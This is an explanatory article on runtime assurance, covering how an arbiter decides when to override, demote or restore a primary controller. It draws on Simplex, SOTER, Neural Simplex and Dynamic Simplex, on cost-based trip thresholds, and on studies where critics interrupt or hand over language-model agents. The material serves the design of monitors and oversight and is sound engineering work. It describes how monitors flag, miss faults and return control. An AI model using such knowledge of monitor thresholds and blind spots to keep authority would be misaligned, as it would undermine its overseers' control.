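# When a runtime arbiter should stop trusting the primary controller

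## What the arbiter has to decide

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a control system before anyone can prove it safe, by monitoring it as it runs and keeping something simpler ready to take over. Most designs have the same three parts, though their names vary. The primary controller is the capable component that normally acts, such as a neural network flying a drone, an AI agent editing files or, in some aircraft, a human pilot. The fallback takes over from it, and can be a simpler controller, another sensor, a person or just a halt. The arbiter decides at run time whether the primary controller may act.

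Runtime assurance is attractive because most of the safety argument depends on the small parts of the system. In their tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note that this argument gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not redo it after every update. They caution that runtime assurance raises confidence in a system but still requires some prior confidence in the primary controller.

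*RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates its test software on a toy version of adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set distance behind the one in front. The primary controller accelerates as hard as it can whenever the gap is longer than the target and brakes as hard as it can otherwise. The fallback corrects the speed gently, in proportion to the error in the gap and the difference in speed between the two cars. At each time step, the arbiter simulates the next stretch of driving and hands control to the fallback if the predicted path brings the car within collision distance of the one in front. Otherwise, the primary controller drives.

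### Overrides and demotions

The arbiter in this example can override the primary controller by blocking or replacing a single action, but the controller keeps its authority afterward. The arbiter keeps no record of these overrides, so at the next step it treats a controller it has overridden five hundred times the same as one it has never overridden.

Now suppose the designer adds a counter, so that after the third rescue in an hour the fallback drives for the rest of the journey. This lasting reduction of the primary controller's authority is a demotion, and the moment the counter reaches three is a trip. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, makes a related distinction between filters that adjust a command and designs that transfer control to a backup. The Simplex architecture, for example, transfers control at the edge of the recoverable region,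 which is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. A transfer need not be a demotion, though, because the cruise-control arbiter also transfers control and may hand it back a tenth of a second later.

Whether the arbiter needs to demote the primary controller depends on how far its overrides can be trusted. Hobbs and colleagues call a mechanism "assured" when its output is always verifiably safe, and such a mechanism keeps the whole system safe whatever the primary controller does. If that guarantee held in full, a controller that needed constant correction would only be inefficient. But the guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the car or aircraft and lapses when the real machine departs too far from the model, so frequent overrides are a warning. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists frequent activation of a safety filter as one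 sign of shrinking safety margins, even when no single event amounts to a failure. The case for demotion rests on the inference that a controller whose actions are often blocked may also take unsafe actions that the arbiter misses.

### Ways of being wrong, and ways of returning

An arbiter that can demote the primary controller may make a false trip, which removes a controller that was fit to continue, or miss a fault, which leaves an unfit one in charge. Stricter rules reduce missed faults but increase false trips, and the right balance depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of elevator doors, where failing to notice a person in the way is very bad but a needless stop is tolerable because there are nearly always stairs.

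False trips are hard to count. If the fallback takes over and nothing bad happens, the primary controller may have been fit, or the arbiter may have prevented an accident. Gao and colleagues note that an alarm isn't false just because it led someone to prevent a failure, so a fair count needs independent evidence that something was going wrong. Operators of real equipment see only the outcome of the choice they made, but a simulator can show what would have happened otherwise. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) regularly saved the complete state of simulated robot arms, then ran each saved state forward many times, with and without an intervention. They ran 128,340 of these branches.

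If the arbiter demotes a controller at a certain level of risk and reinstates it just below that level, a controller hovering near the threshold will repeatedly lose and regain control. Engineers call this chatter, and Hobbs and colleagues mention worn actuators and jolted passengers among its effects. The usual remedy is hysteresis. A thermostat set for 20 degrees, for example, might switch the heating on at 19 and off at 21, and leave it unchanged in between. Similarly, an arbiter with hysteresis requires stronger evidence to restore control than to let the controller keep it. ThriftyDAgger, a robot-learning method that Gao and colleagues describe, calls in a human when a situation looks novel or risky. It returns control to the robot only when the robot's proposed action agrees with the human's and the estimated risk has fallen below a second threshold.

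Latching is stricter. A latched component stays demoted until a specified event, such as a repair or a person's approval, even if it looks healthy again. A household circuit breaker, for example, keeps the current off after the fault clears until somebody resets the switch. Hobbs and colleagues use "latched" more broadly, for any system where the backup keeps control until a separate release condition holds, which may be just the passing of a fixed period of time. Their unlatched systems give control back as soon as the violation ends, as the cruise-control arbiter does.

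### Five questions for any arbiter

Designs that share almost no hardware can still be compared on five points:

- What triggers a trip?
- How long does the arbiter remember failures?
- What does a false trip cost?
- How good is the fallback?
- What restores authority?

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* has a similar checklist for monitoring robots. For each monitored condition, designers should state the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who confirms or resolves the event. The checklist covers the trigger, the response and part of the return. It omits memory and the consequences of a false trip, which are often where two otherwise similar arbiters differ.

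A false alarm can do more harm than a correct alarm prevents. In the *RESCUE* experiments, robot policies attempted household manipulation tasks, and in the two main test conditions they failed in 11% to 14% of attempts. The fallback was to stop and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted one such reset as equivalent to running ten typical successful attempts. Under that assumption, stopping a doomed attempt at its first step saves less than a quarter of a reset, whereas interrupting a good attempt wastes more than a whole one. Even an ideal detector that caught every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. A simple real monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, had a break-even false-alarm rate of about 1% in one of those conditions, but its actual rate was 7.25%.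 The researchers assumed the value of a reset, and a robot that could damage something would have more to gain from stopping. However, the monitor was still worse than no monitor when they counted a reset as only two successful attempts.

When the same alarms triggered a short scripted manoeuvre (freeze, release the object, back away, carry on) instead of a full reset, the excess loss fell by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor. In the main conditions, this was still not enough to show a benefit over leaving the robots alone. The manoeuvre was also not reliably better than continuing. For one policy it raised the number of failed runs with a recoverable moment from 14 to 33 out of 66, but for some deliberately weakened policies it lowered the number.

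Halting is also a fallback, and it can be unsafe, though people tend to assume otherwise. Gao and colleagues point out that a legged robot frozen in mid-stride may fall over. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) extends the warning to human escalation and backup controllers, which are safe only under conditions that somebody has to check. For example, escalating to a person who needs thirty seconds to understand the situation doesn't work if the hazard arrives in five seconds.

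### A rule for weighing the two mistakes

Decision theory offers a simple rule for the trigger. Let *p* be the probability that the primary controller is unfit, *M* the cost of keeping an unfit controller, and *F* the cost of demoting a fit one. Keeping the controller has an expected cost of *pM*. Demoting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Demotion is the cheaper choice when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

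If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a missed fault is ten times as harmful as a false trip, the threshold drops to 1/11, or about 9%, and the arbiter should demote a controller even when it is probably fine. The rule comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which gives the parallel example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same rule to alerts in security operations centres and adds a provision for escalating uncertain alerts that fall slightly below the threshold.

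Most of the difficulty is in setting *F* and *M*. Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines and shows the error in a well-known credit dataset, where the listed cost of refusing a loan depended on whether the applicant would have repaid, although the bank's cash flow was the same either way. An arbiter's designer can make the same mistake. A slow fallback is slow after both correct and false demotions, so *M* should be the harm that demotion avoids minus the cost of running on the fallback. *F* also depends on how a demoted controller regains authority. If it does so within a minute, *F* is small and weak evidence is enough to justify demotion, but having to wait for an engineer to sign a form raises both *F* and the threshold.

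Experiments with AI agents confirm how much these quantities matter. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a critic that predicted failure and then either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. If intervention rescues a share *r* of failing runs and ruins a share *d* of succeeding runs, it helps only when the agent's failure rate exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*), which is the cost rule with *d* in place of *F* and *r* in place of *M*. The critic was accurate, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking, but it cut one model's success rate on a question-answering benchmark by about 26 percentage points. It helped on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores at which the agents nearly always failed. In a pilot of 50 tasks with one model, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, which put the threshold at about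 82%, below the model's failure rate of 89%. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. These interventions were overrides that left the agent in charge, so *r* and *d* largely reflected how well it coped with interruption. For a demotion, they would depend far more on the fallback.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to acting on *p* alone in *Calibration Is Not Control*. Two moments in an agent's work can have the same risk of failure, even though handing over to a stronger model would save the task in one and the task is already lost in the other, whoever takes over. When they replayed ALFWorld runs from the same points with different actions, they found both situations at the high end of the risk scale. Above a predicted failure risk of 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Making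 the risk estimates more accurate as probabilities did not separate the two situations. Training the controller on the results of intervening did, and on 300 new tasks with a real handover it raised success from 37% to 45% while handing over less often. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

The experiments rule out a single fixed threshold chosen without regard to what the fallback can do at that moment. They do less damage to the cost rule, which doesn't require *M* to be the same everywhere. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that where costs vary from case to case, each case can have its own threshold. When the fallback cannot rescue anything, *M* shrinks towards zero and the threshold for handing over rises towards 100%.

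### How quickly flags add up

The arbiter also needs a value for *p*, which it has to get from its own record of flags, or actions that looked unsafe. This evidence can build quickly. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 1% of controllers are unfit at the outset, and that the monitor flags 0.4% of a fit controller's actions and 20% of an unfit one's. An unfit controller's action is then 50 times as likely to be flagged, so by Bayes' rule each flag multiplies the odds of unfitness by 50. The odds are 1 to 99 at the start, 50 to 99 after one flag, 2,500 to 99 after two, and 125,000 to 99 after three.

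| Flags in a row | Probability that the controller is unfit | Costs for which this is the first flag to justify demotion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 34% | *M* is ten times *F* (threshold 9%) |
| 2 | about 96% | *M* equals *F* (threshold 50%) |
| 3 | about 99.9% | *F* is fifty times *M* (threshold 98%) |

A five-hundredfold change in the ratio of *F* to *M* changes the number of flags needed to trip the arbiter by only two. When the monitor discriminates this well, a few flags are enough across a wide range of stakes, and a designer can get close to the right threshold with rough estimates of *F* and *M*.

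Actions that pass without a flag are evidence that the controller is fit. In the illustration, an unfit controller gets 80% of its actions through and a fit one 99.6%, so each clean action multiplies the odds of unfitness by about 0.8, and about eighteen clean actions cancel one flag. When wrongly demoting the controller and wrongly trusting it are equally harmful, a second flag justifies demotion only if no more than fourteen clean actions have come since the first. An arbiter that counted flags but ignored clean actions would eventually demote every controller, because even a fit one collects about four flags per thousand actions.

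An arbiter can also be too forgiving, however. By the same arithmetic, a controller with a hundred clean actions would need seven flags in a row before the probability that it is unfit reached 50%. The calculation assumes that a controller is permanently fit or unfit. But sensors wear out and software changes, and a good record from last month is weak evidence about a part that broke this morning. Real arbiters therefore discount the past, often with a count-and-threshold rule that adds up failures, gives old ones less weight and trips when the total reaches a limit.

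### Flags that share a cause

Multiplying the odds by 50 for each flag is right only if the flags are independent once we know whether the controller is fit, and they seldom are. A robot facing an awkward object, or a coding agent stuck on a badly described bug, may draw flag after flag for the same reason. Suppose that after a first flag the obstacle is still there, and the monitor flags a fit controller's next action 50% of the time and an unfit one's 60% of the time. The second flag then multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The probability that the controller is unfit rises from 34% to 38%, instead of the 96% calculated by assuming independence. If demoting a fit controller is as bad as keeping an unfit one, it would take five flags in a row to justify demotion, rather than two.

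Elkan describes the same defect in naive Bayes classifiers, which treat every piece of evidence as independent within each class. Their probabilities are usually too extreme, but they tend to rank cases correctly. Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) also says that the cost formula gives the best threshold only when probabilities are well calibrated. For an arbiter, this means replaying logged runs to see which flag count works, since the count the formula gives will probably be too low.

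Recent work on AI agents suggests that shared causes are common. According to *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a coding agent's failure may come from the difficulty of the issue, the ability of the model or chance, and whether stopping, switching or retrying can help depends on the cause. If the issue is too hard, demoting the agent may only hand it to a fallback that also fails. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, to measure how much of a monitor's apparent skill remains when difficulty is held constant. In the *RESCUE* data, much of the progress monitor's apparent skill came from run length. Every failed run there ran out of time, so a score based on run length alone identified the failures perfectly. The monitor scored 0.979 over whole runs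 but 0.637 when given only an early part of each.

The shared cause can also lie outside the primary controller. Gao and colleagues warn that one stale estimate of the robot's position can corrupt both the planner and the filter that checks it. The arbiter may then flag a sound controller repeatedly because of the same bad estimate. Flags from different tasks, times and sensors deserve more weight than an equal number in one burst. A cautious design might count a burst on a single task as one event, though it would then be slower to catch a controller that had just broken.

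## A drone controller that loses and regains control by position

Some arbiters choose the controller based only on the machine's current state, rather than on the primary controller's record of flags. That state includes the machine's position, its speed and whatever else limits what it can do next. The fallback takes over when the machine gets too close to danger, and the primary controller regains control once the machine has moved away.

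Most of these designs descend from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha's group at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s to make software upgrades safer. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose manager refused to install a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote, but voting doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the upgrade has no effect because the rest outvote them, and if they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new version makes the whole system fail.

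Simplex drops the requirement that the versions agree. The new program runs the machine while the machine stays within its safety limits, and a simple, trusted controller takes over if it doesn't. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a computer keeps balanced upright. They invited audiences to rewrite the controller and insert bugs while it was running, and the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

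### Why the switch has to come early

A trusted fallback is only useful if it takes over while it can still prevent harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't crashed yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. States like this are outside the recoverable region.

The size of the recoverable region depends on the fallback as well as the danger. Suppose a vehicle with a top speed of 10 m/s is heading for a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed *v* with braking *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), so the vehicle needs 10 m from top speed and 2.5 m from half that speed. If its brakes were half as strong, both distances would double and the region would shrink.

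This is also why the arbiter can't just check that the next state is free of collisions. Suppose it checks every half-second and finds the vehicle 6 m from the wall at top speed. At the next check the vehicle will be 1 m from the wall and still undamaged, so an arbiter that checked only for collisions would leave the primary controller in charge. But the vehicle needed 10 m to stop, so the crash was already unavoidable. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) also reject a next-state check because physical systems have inertia.

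### SOTER's switching rule

Engineers worked out when to take control away from the primary controller before they worked out when to give it back. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, formalise a basic version of Simplex in which the fallback may run for any length of time once it has taken over, and they need a separate rule for the return. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built a programming framework for robots that includes both directions. At every check, the arbiter works through three lines:

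1. If the fallback is in control and the present state lies inside a "safer" set, give control to the primary controller.
2. Otherwise, if the primary controller is in control and the states reachable within two checking periods are not all safe, give control to the fallback.
3. Otherwise, change nothing.

The reachable states in the second line are all those that some sequence of commands could produce, including commands that the primary controller would never send. The arbiter therefore needs only the range of commands the primary controller can output, not a model of that controller.

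In the illustration, "safe" means that the vehicle has room to stop, and the checking period is 0.5 s. The vehicle can cover 10 m in two periods and then needs another 10 m to brake, so the fallback takes over at any check that finds it less than 20 m from the wall. (This simplified arbiter assumes top speed at all times. An exact calculation would let a slower vehicle get closer.)

The worst case shows why the rule allows for two periods of travel. Suppose the vehicle is at exactly 20 m at one check, so the arbiter lets it continue. At the next check it is at 15 m, and the arbiter switches to the fallback. The fallback also runs only once every half-second, so the vehicle may travel another 5 m before it brakes. That leaves 10 m, which is just enough to stop. If the rule allowed for only one period, the arbiter would switch below 15 m, and the same timing would leave 5 m.

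The first line of the rule provides the hysteresis. If control returned at 20 m, the primary controller could head straight back towards the wall and lose control again at the next check. Returning control only at 30 m puts 10 m between the two thresholds. The vehicle needs at least one second to cover that distance in either direction, so switches are always at least one second apart. But the slower controller also stays in charge for longer after each takeover. Desai and colleagues leave the programmer to choose the gap.

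### What the safety proof needs

Desai and colleagues prove that the system never leaves the safe set, provided that four conditions hold:

- **Timing.** The arbiter runs once per checking period, and both controllers run at least that often. They must also control the same outputs.
- **A safe fallback.** From any safe state, the fallback keeps the system safe indefinitely.
- **Recovery.** From any safe state, the fallback eventually brings the system into the safer set and keeps it there for at least one period.
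- **Margin.** From any state in the safer set, no sequence of commands can make the system unsafe within two periods.

The proof works from one check to the next. If the fallback keeps control, the second condition is enough. If control has just returned to the primary controller, the margin guarantees two safe periods, and the next check comes after one. If the primary controller keeps control, the arbiter has just confirmed that the next two periods are safe. If the fallback is taking over, the previous check left at least one safe period, during which the fallback is certain to run.

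The second condition requires the safe set to lie within the fallback's recoverable region. Not touching the wall isn't enough, because no brakes could stop a vehicle in time if it was 1 m away at top speed.

The recovery condition ensures that the primary controller eventually regains control, and the proof of safety doesn't use it. A fallback that only brakes can't meet this condition when the return of control depends on position. In the illustration, the vehicle would stop less than 20 m from the wall and stay there, but the primary controller regains control only at 30 m. The fallback therefore has to reverse the vehicle as well as stop it.

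Timing conditions are easy to overlook. Slagel and colleagues used a computer proof assistant to verify a drone that follows another and brakes when it gets too close. They discovered only during the proof that the interval between checks needed an upper limit.

### The drone experiments

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a surveillance drone, in simulation and on real hardware. The drone had to patrol a city, avoid obstacles, and land before its battery ran out. They simplified the problem by using stationary obstacles at known positions, leaving out wind, and assuming accurate estimates of the drone's position.

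The drone had three arbiters, each with its own fallback. The first supervised the low-level flight controller, which came from a widely used autopilot. This controller was fast on its own, but it overshot at high speed and hit obstacles. The fallback was a slower controller that the researchers generated with a tool for guaranteed-safe tracking. Flying between a set of test points took an average of 10 seconds with the autopilot's controller alone, 24 seconds with the fallback alone, and 14 seconds with SOTER switching between them.

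The second arbiter monitored the battery. Its fallback landed the drone when the remaining charge, minus the most the drone could use in two checking periods, might not cover a landing from maximum height. The primary controller regained control only when the charge was above 85%, so the drone had to be recharged before it could fly again. The flight arbiter had no gap between the points where the primary controller lost and regained control, because the researchers put the edge of its safer set exactly where the fallback takes over.

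The third arbiter checked the route planner, in which the researchers had deliberately planted bugs that sometimes sent the drone through obstacles.

In the longest test, a simulated drone flew to randomly chosen points for 104 hours and covered about 1,505 km. The primary controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. Desai and colleagues count 109 takeovers in which a fallback prevented a possible failure, or about one an hour. The drone also crashed 34 times. In each crash the arbiter had ordered the switch, but the computer did not run the fallback soon enough for the drone to recover. Desai and colleagues don't say whether the 109 takeovers include the crashes, so the share of cases in which the fallback came too late is somewhere between roughly a quarter and a third.

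These crashes don't contradict the proof, because the timing condition did not hold on the computer that ran the test. Desai and colleagues believe that an operating system with guaranteed scheduling would prevent the crashes. But they show that an "assured" mechanism can fail in practice, and each extra takeover was another chance for it to fail.

It is harder to establish how many of the 109 takeovers were needless, because the researchers did not replay the same moments without the switch. Some may have interrupted a flight that would have gone well.

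### Reducing needless switches

SOTER's rule will sometimes switch to the fallback even when the primary controller would have kept the vehicle safe. Suppose the vehicle in the illustration has a planned route that turns away 16 m from the wall. The fallback still takes over below 20 m, because different commands could bring the vehicle closer than the planned route would.

More frequent checks shorten the switching distance, which falls from 20 m to 12 m with a check every 0.1 s and rises to 30 m with a check every second. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which describes a version of the framework for the Robot Operating System, shows a similar effect: the drone stays further from the walls when the arbiter looks more waypoints ahead.

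Another cause is an underestimate of the recoverable region. Engineers usually can't calculate the region exactly, so they use a smaller one they can prove safe, and the arbiter then takes control away in places where the fallback could still have kept the system safe. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, correct this while the system runs. When the primary controller tries to leave the known region, the fallback takes over as usual, but the software also analyses the state the primary controller was heading for. If it can prove that the fallback would be safe from there, it adds that state to the region and doesn't intervene there next time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give the arbiter several fallbacks to choose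 from. They do the computationally demanding analysis in advance and assemble the region for the current conditions at run time, so a decision takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

The choice of switching test can matter even more. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that simulate what will happen next instead of allowing for every possible command. All three use a backup manoeuvre that ends somewhere the machine can stay safely, such as a lay-by.

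Model Predictive Shielding simulates the primary controller for one more checking interval, followed by the backup manoeuvre. The primary controller continues if the simulated path is safe all the way to the refuge; otherwise, the backup takes over at once. The second method, gatekeeper, runs the same test with many switching times, up to a chosen horizon, and lets the primary controller continue if any of them passes. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that Model Predictive Shielding accepts, because one interval is among the switching times it tries. The third method, the backup control barrier function, is a form of override. Instead of handing over control, it makes the smallest change to each command that satisfies constraints designed to keep the backup manoeuvre available.

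The tests used two simulated settings, with five randomised trials in each. In the first, a robot had to travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot could hide in a pocket at the side. In the second, a car drove in a clear lane, with a moving obstacle in the next lane and an empty lane beyond it. The backup manoeuvre was to change to the empty lane.

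| Method | Hallway: primary controller's commands left unchanged | Hallway: reached the goal | Highway: primary controller's commands left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

In the hallway, the first two methods sent the robot back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. Past a certain point, the robot can't get back to the pocket before the obstacle but can still reach the goal, which is also a refuge. A test that checks only for an early retreat rejects that part of the trip. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once, let the obstacle pass and then reached the goal. On the highway, the other two methods forced lane changes even though the car's own lane was clear.

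The extra simulations take time. In the hallway, the original version of gatekeeper needed 10.86 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.31 for Model Predictive Shielding, but running the simulations in parallel cut gatekeeper's time to 1.30. Kim and colleagues add that gatekeeper loses most of its advantage if the horizon is too short, and that all three methods depend on a good backup manoeuvre and an accurate model. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) derives limits on how much worse gatekeeper's paths can be than the best possible ones.

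SOTER's proof holds whatever the primary controller does, whereas gatekeeper relies on a prediction of that controller's behaviour, which covered an average of six seconds in these tests. If a neural network serving as the primary controller reacts to something the simulation left out, the machine may end up where the backup manoeuvre no longer works. A designer who can't predict the primary controller may have to accept more needless switches.

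### No record of past failures

Between checks, SOTER's arbiter stores only which controller is in charge, so it keeps no count of takeovers. If the primary controller in the illustration drives at the wall once a minute, it loses control once a minute and regains it each time the fallback has moved the vehicle 30 m away. The gap between the thresholds slows this cycle slightly, but the conditions for regaining control are the same the hundredth time as the first. The same is true of the route planner with the planted bugs, which regains control once the vehicle is in a safe position, whether or not anyone has fixed the software.

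Related designs have the same limitation. In Mehmood and colleagues' version of Simplex, the arbiter stores a safe backup plan and follows it when it rejects a new plan from the primary controller. It accepts the primary controller again as soon as one new plan passes the safety check, even if it has just rejected the previous one. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for a delivery robot on a two-metre-wide pavement. The robot must stay under the fallback for a minimum time before the primary controller can regain control. This wait lets the robot settle and prevents rapid switching, but it doesn't get longer after repeated failures. Maderbacher and colleagues' system learns from past takeovers only by finding more places where the primary controller may stay in charge.

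The lack of a record matters because fallbacks sometimes fail. If this one fails once in every thousand takeovers, a drone whose primary controller requires a takeover every minute would crash about every 17 hours, while one whose controller requires a takeover once a month would crash about every 83 years. SOTER would return control to both controllers under the same conditions.

Adding a counter is difficult because a takeover can be weak evidence against the primary controller. In the highway test, Model Predictive Shielding overrode the primary controller about a third of the time, but the same controller drove safely under gatekeeper without any intervention. A counter added to Model Predictive Shielding would soon have demoted a controller that could drive safely.

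The test for switching therefore shouldn't automatically be the test for demotion too. The arbiter has to switch early, while the fallback can still recover the drone, so it will sometimes switch when nothing was wrong. Before counting a takeover towards a lasting penalty, such as retraining or removal after too many faults, the arbiter could replay the moment in simulation and check whether the primary controller's commands would have taken the drone out of the recoverable region.

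## Controllers that must improve or wait before they return

SOTER gives control back once the machine is in a safe position, whatever caused the takeover. The original Simplex was stricter. After one unsafe command, it kept the primary controller disabled until a person re-enabled it. Two later designs fall between these. Neural Simplex retrains the primary controller while the fallback is in charge, and Dynamic Simplex forecasts upcoming conditions before returning control.

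### A fallback that never gives control back

Some fallbacks cannot be reversed. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a six-rotor drone whose fallback cuts the motors and opens a parachute. The drone had to stay inside a box of airspace, and without intervention, random wind blew it out on about a quarter of flights.

Lazarus and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, to decide when to open the drone's parachute. The software lost 1 point if the drone left the box and α points if the parachute opened. If the parachute always kept the drone inside, opening it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of leaving exceeded α, so α is the threshold in the cost rule. The learned trigger gave a better balance between staying inside the box and opening the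 parachute than a trigger that opened it whenever the drone came within a set distance of the edge.

The trigger was harder to learn because the fallback could not be reversed. In early attempts the software opened the parachute on every flight, so it never finished a mission and couldn't learn that most openings were unnecessary. The researchers had to start the training from flights recorded under the fixed-distance trigger. They left returning control to the primary controller for future work.

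### Retraining the primary controller

In the design that Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) describe in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the primary controller is a neural network. The fallback takes over when the network's next command would take the machine out of the recoverable region within one time step. The network then runs in shadow mode, which means that it still proposes commands but none of them reaches the machine. Each proposal becomes a training example:

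1. The network proposes a command for the machine's present state, and the training software adds a little random noise for variety.
2. A simulator works out where that command would have taken the machine one step later.
3. The software gives the command a penalty if it would have left the recoverable region, and otherwise a score for performance.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the network from a pool that holds these examples and those from its original training.

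The command that caused the takeover also goes into the pool. The software doesn't train the network on the fallback's commands, because the network would then learn to imitate a slower controller.

Phan and colleagues found that keeping unsafe commands as penalised training examples worked much better than the common practice of replacing each one with a safe command and training on the replacement. They trained networks both ways to balance a simulated pendulum, using two different algorithms. The networks trained on replacements produced an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Those trained on penalised unsafe commands produced none in runs of 500 steps. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, also penalise a controller in training whenever the arbiter overrides it. With one of their learning algorithms, the trained controllers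 needed no overrides in any of three simulated balancing and hovering tasks.

Phan and colleagues use two conditions for returning control. For the pendulum and an artificial pancreas, the arbiter simulates the network for ten steps from the present state and returns control if none of its commands would cause a takeover. For a small wheeled rover, the arbiter checks only the distance to the nearest obstacle. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the network loses control if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle, and it regains control when the rover is 0.81 m away. The difference between the two distances equals five steps of travel at top speed, so at least four steps, or 0.4 seconds, pass before the network can lose control again.

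After a period of operation with retraining, the researchers tested the old and new versions of each network without an arbiter. Both versions started from the same 1,000 random states.

| Simulated task | Runs with retraining | Runs with a takeover | Unsafe test runs before retraining | Unsafe test runs after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 10,000 | 456 | 100 | 8 |
| Artificial pancreas | 10,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 0 |
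| Pendulum | 2,000 | 28 | 976 | 0 |

The rover also reached its target more often, in 970 runs instead of 865. This took about 71,000 retraining updates, whereas 3 million further steps of ordinary training still left 78 unsafe runs. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to retraining's focus on situations close to a takeover. The pancreas and pendulum results are less impressive because the researchers had deliberately undertrained both networks. Still, all the takeovers in the pancreas test happened in the first 400 of 10,000 runs.

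### What retraining repairs

These networks learned to do more than avoid the particular commands that had failed, since the test runs began from new states. It is uncertain how much more they learned. The rover's twelve obstacles and its target stayed in the same places throughout, so its network may have learned only that layout. Phan and colleagues report that the original network performed fairly well on new layouts, but they give no such result for the retrained one.

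Retraining also can't fix a problem outside the network. The simulator determines which proposals are penalized, so if a patient responds to insulin differently from the simulated patient, the network will learn what is safe for the simulated patient instead of the real one. If a sensor has failed, the network may adapt to the bad readings while the sensor stays broken. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can observe the machine's full state, and they leave model errors to future work.

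Neither condition for return shows that the retraining has worked. The distance check does not test the network, so the rover's network regains control at 0.81 m however little it has improved. The simulated check tests the retrained network for only ten steps from one state. Improvement was uneven. After 20,000 updates, the rover's network still produced unsafe commands in 79 of the 1,000 test runs, and the number of runs that timed out had risen from 35 to 49. The arbiter would still have caught the unsafe commands, but a designer who wanted the network to regain control only after improving would have to add a test, such as a set of simulated runs that the network must pass first.

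### Forecasting before control returns

Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Simplex*, leave the primary controller unchanged and try to predict whether it will cope with the conditions ahead. Their primary controller is a neural network that drives a car in the CARLA simulator using three forward-facing cameras. The fallback is an autopilot that is usually slower.

The arbiter takes control from the primary controller based only on present conditions. A model trained on 111,800 short simulated drives with each controller estimates the speed and collision risk of both in those conditions. Each controller's score is its estimated speed minus its estimated collision risk, and the fallback takes over if its score is higher.

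Luo and colleagues model the return as a semi-Markov decision process. A Markov decision process models repeated choices in which the present state and the chosen action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. The "semi" version also lets the time between choices vary. A choice arises whenever the car enters a new stretch of road, the weather or traffic changes, a camera fails, or an alarm starts or stops. The state includes all these conditions, the car's speed, the controller in charge and the number of switches so far. The only actions are to switch controllers or keep the current one.

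The reward for a choice about returning control is

speed − collision risk − 0.5 × switching charge.

The penalty for returning to the primary controller is zero until the second switch. From then on it is *n*/*m*, where *n* is the number of switches so far and *m* is the most that could happen within the planning period. Each further switch makes the next return harder to justify, so the arbiter takes earlier switches into account, which SOTER does not. But the count rises regardless of why the switch happened, so a car that changes controllers because of passing showers builds up the same penalty as one whose network keeps making mistakes. The penalty never applies when the fallback takes over, since it could delay an urgent takeover.

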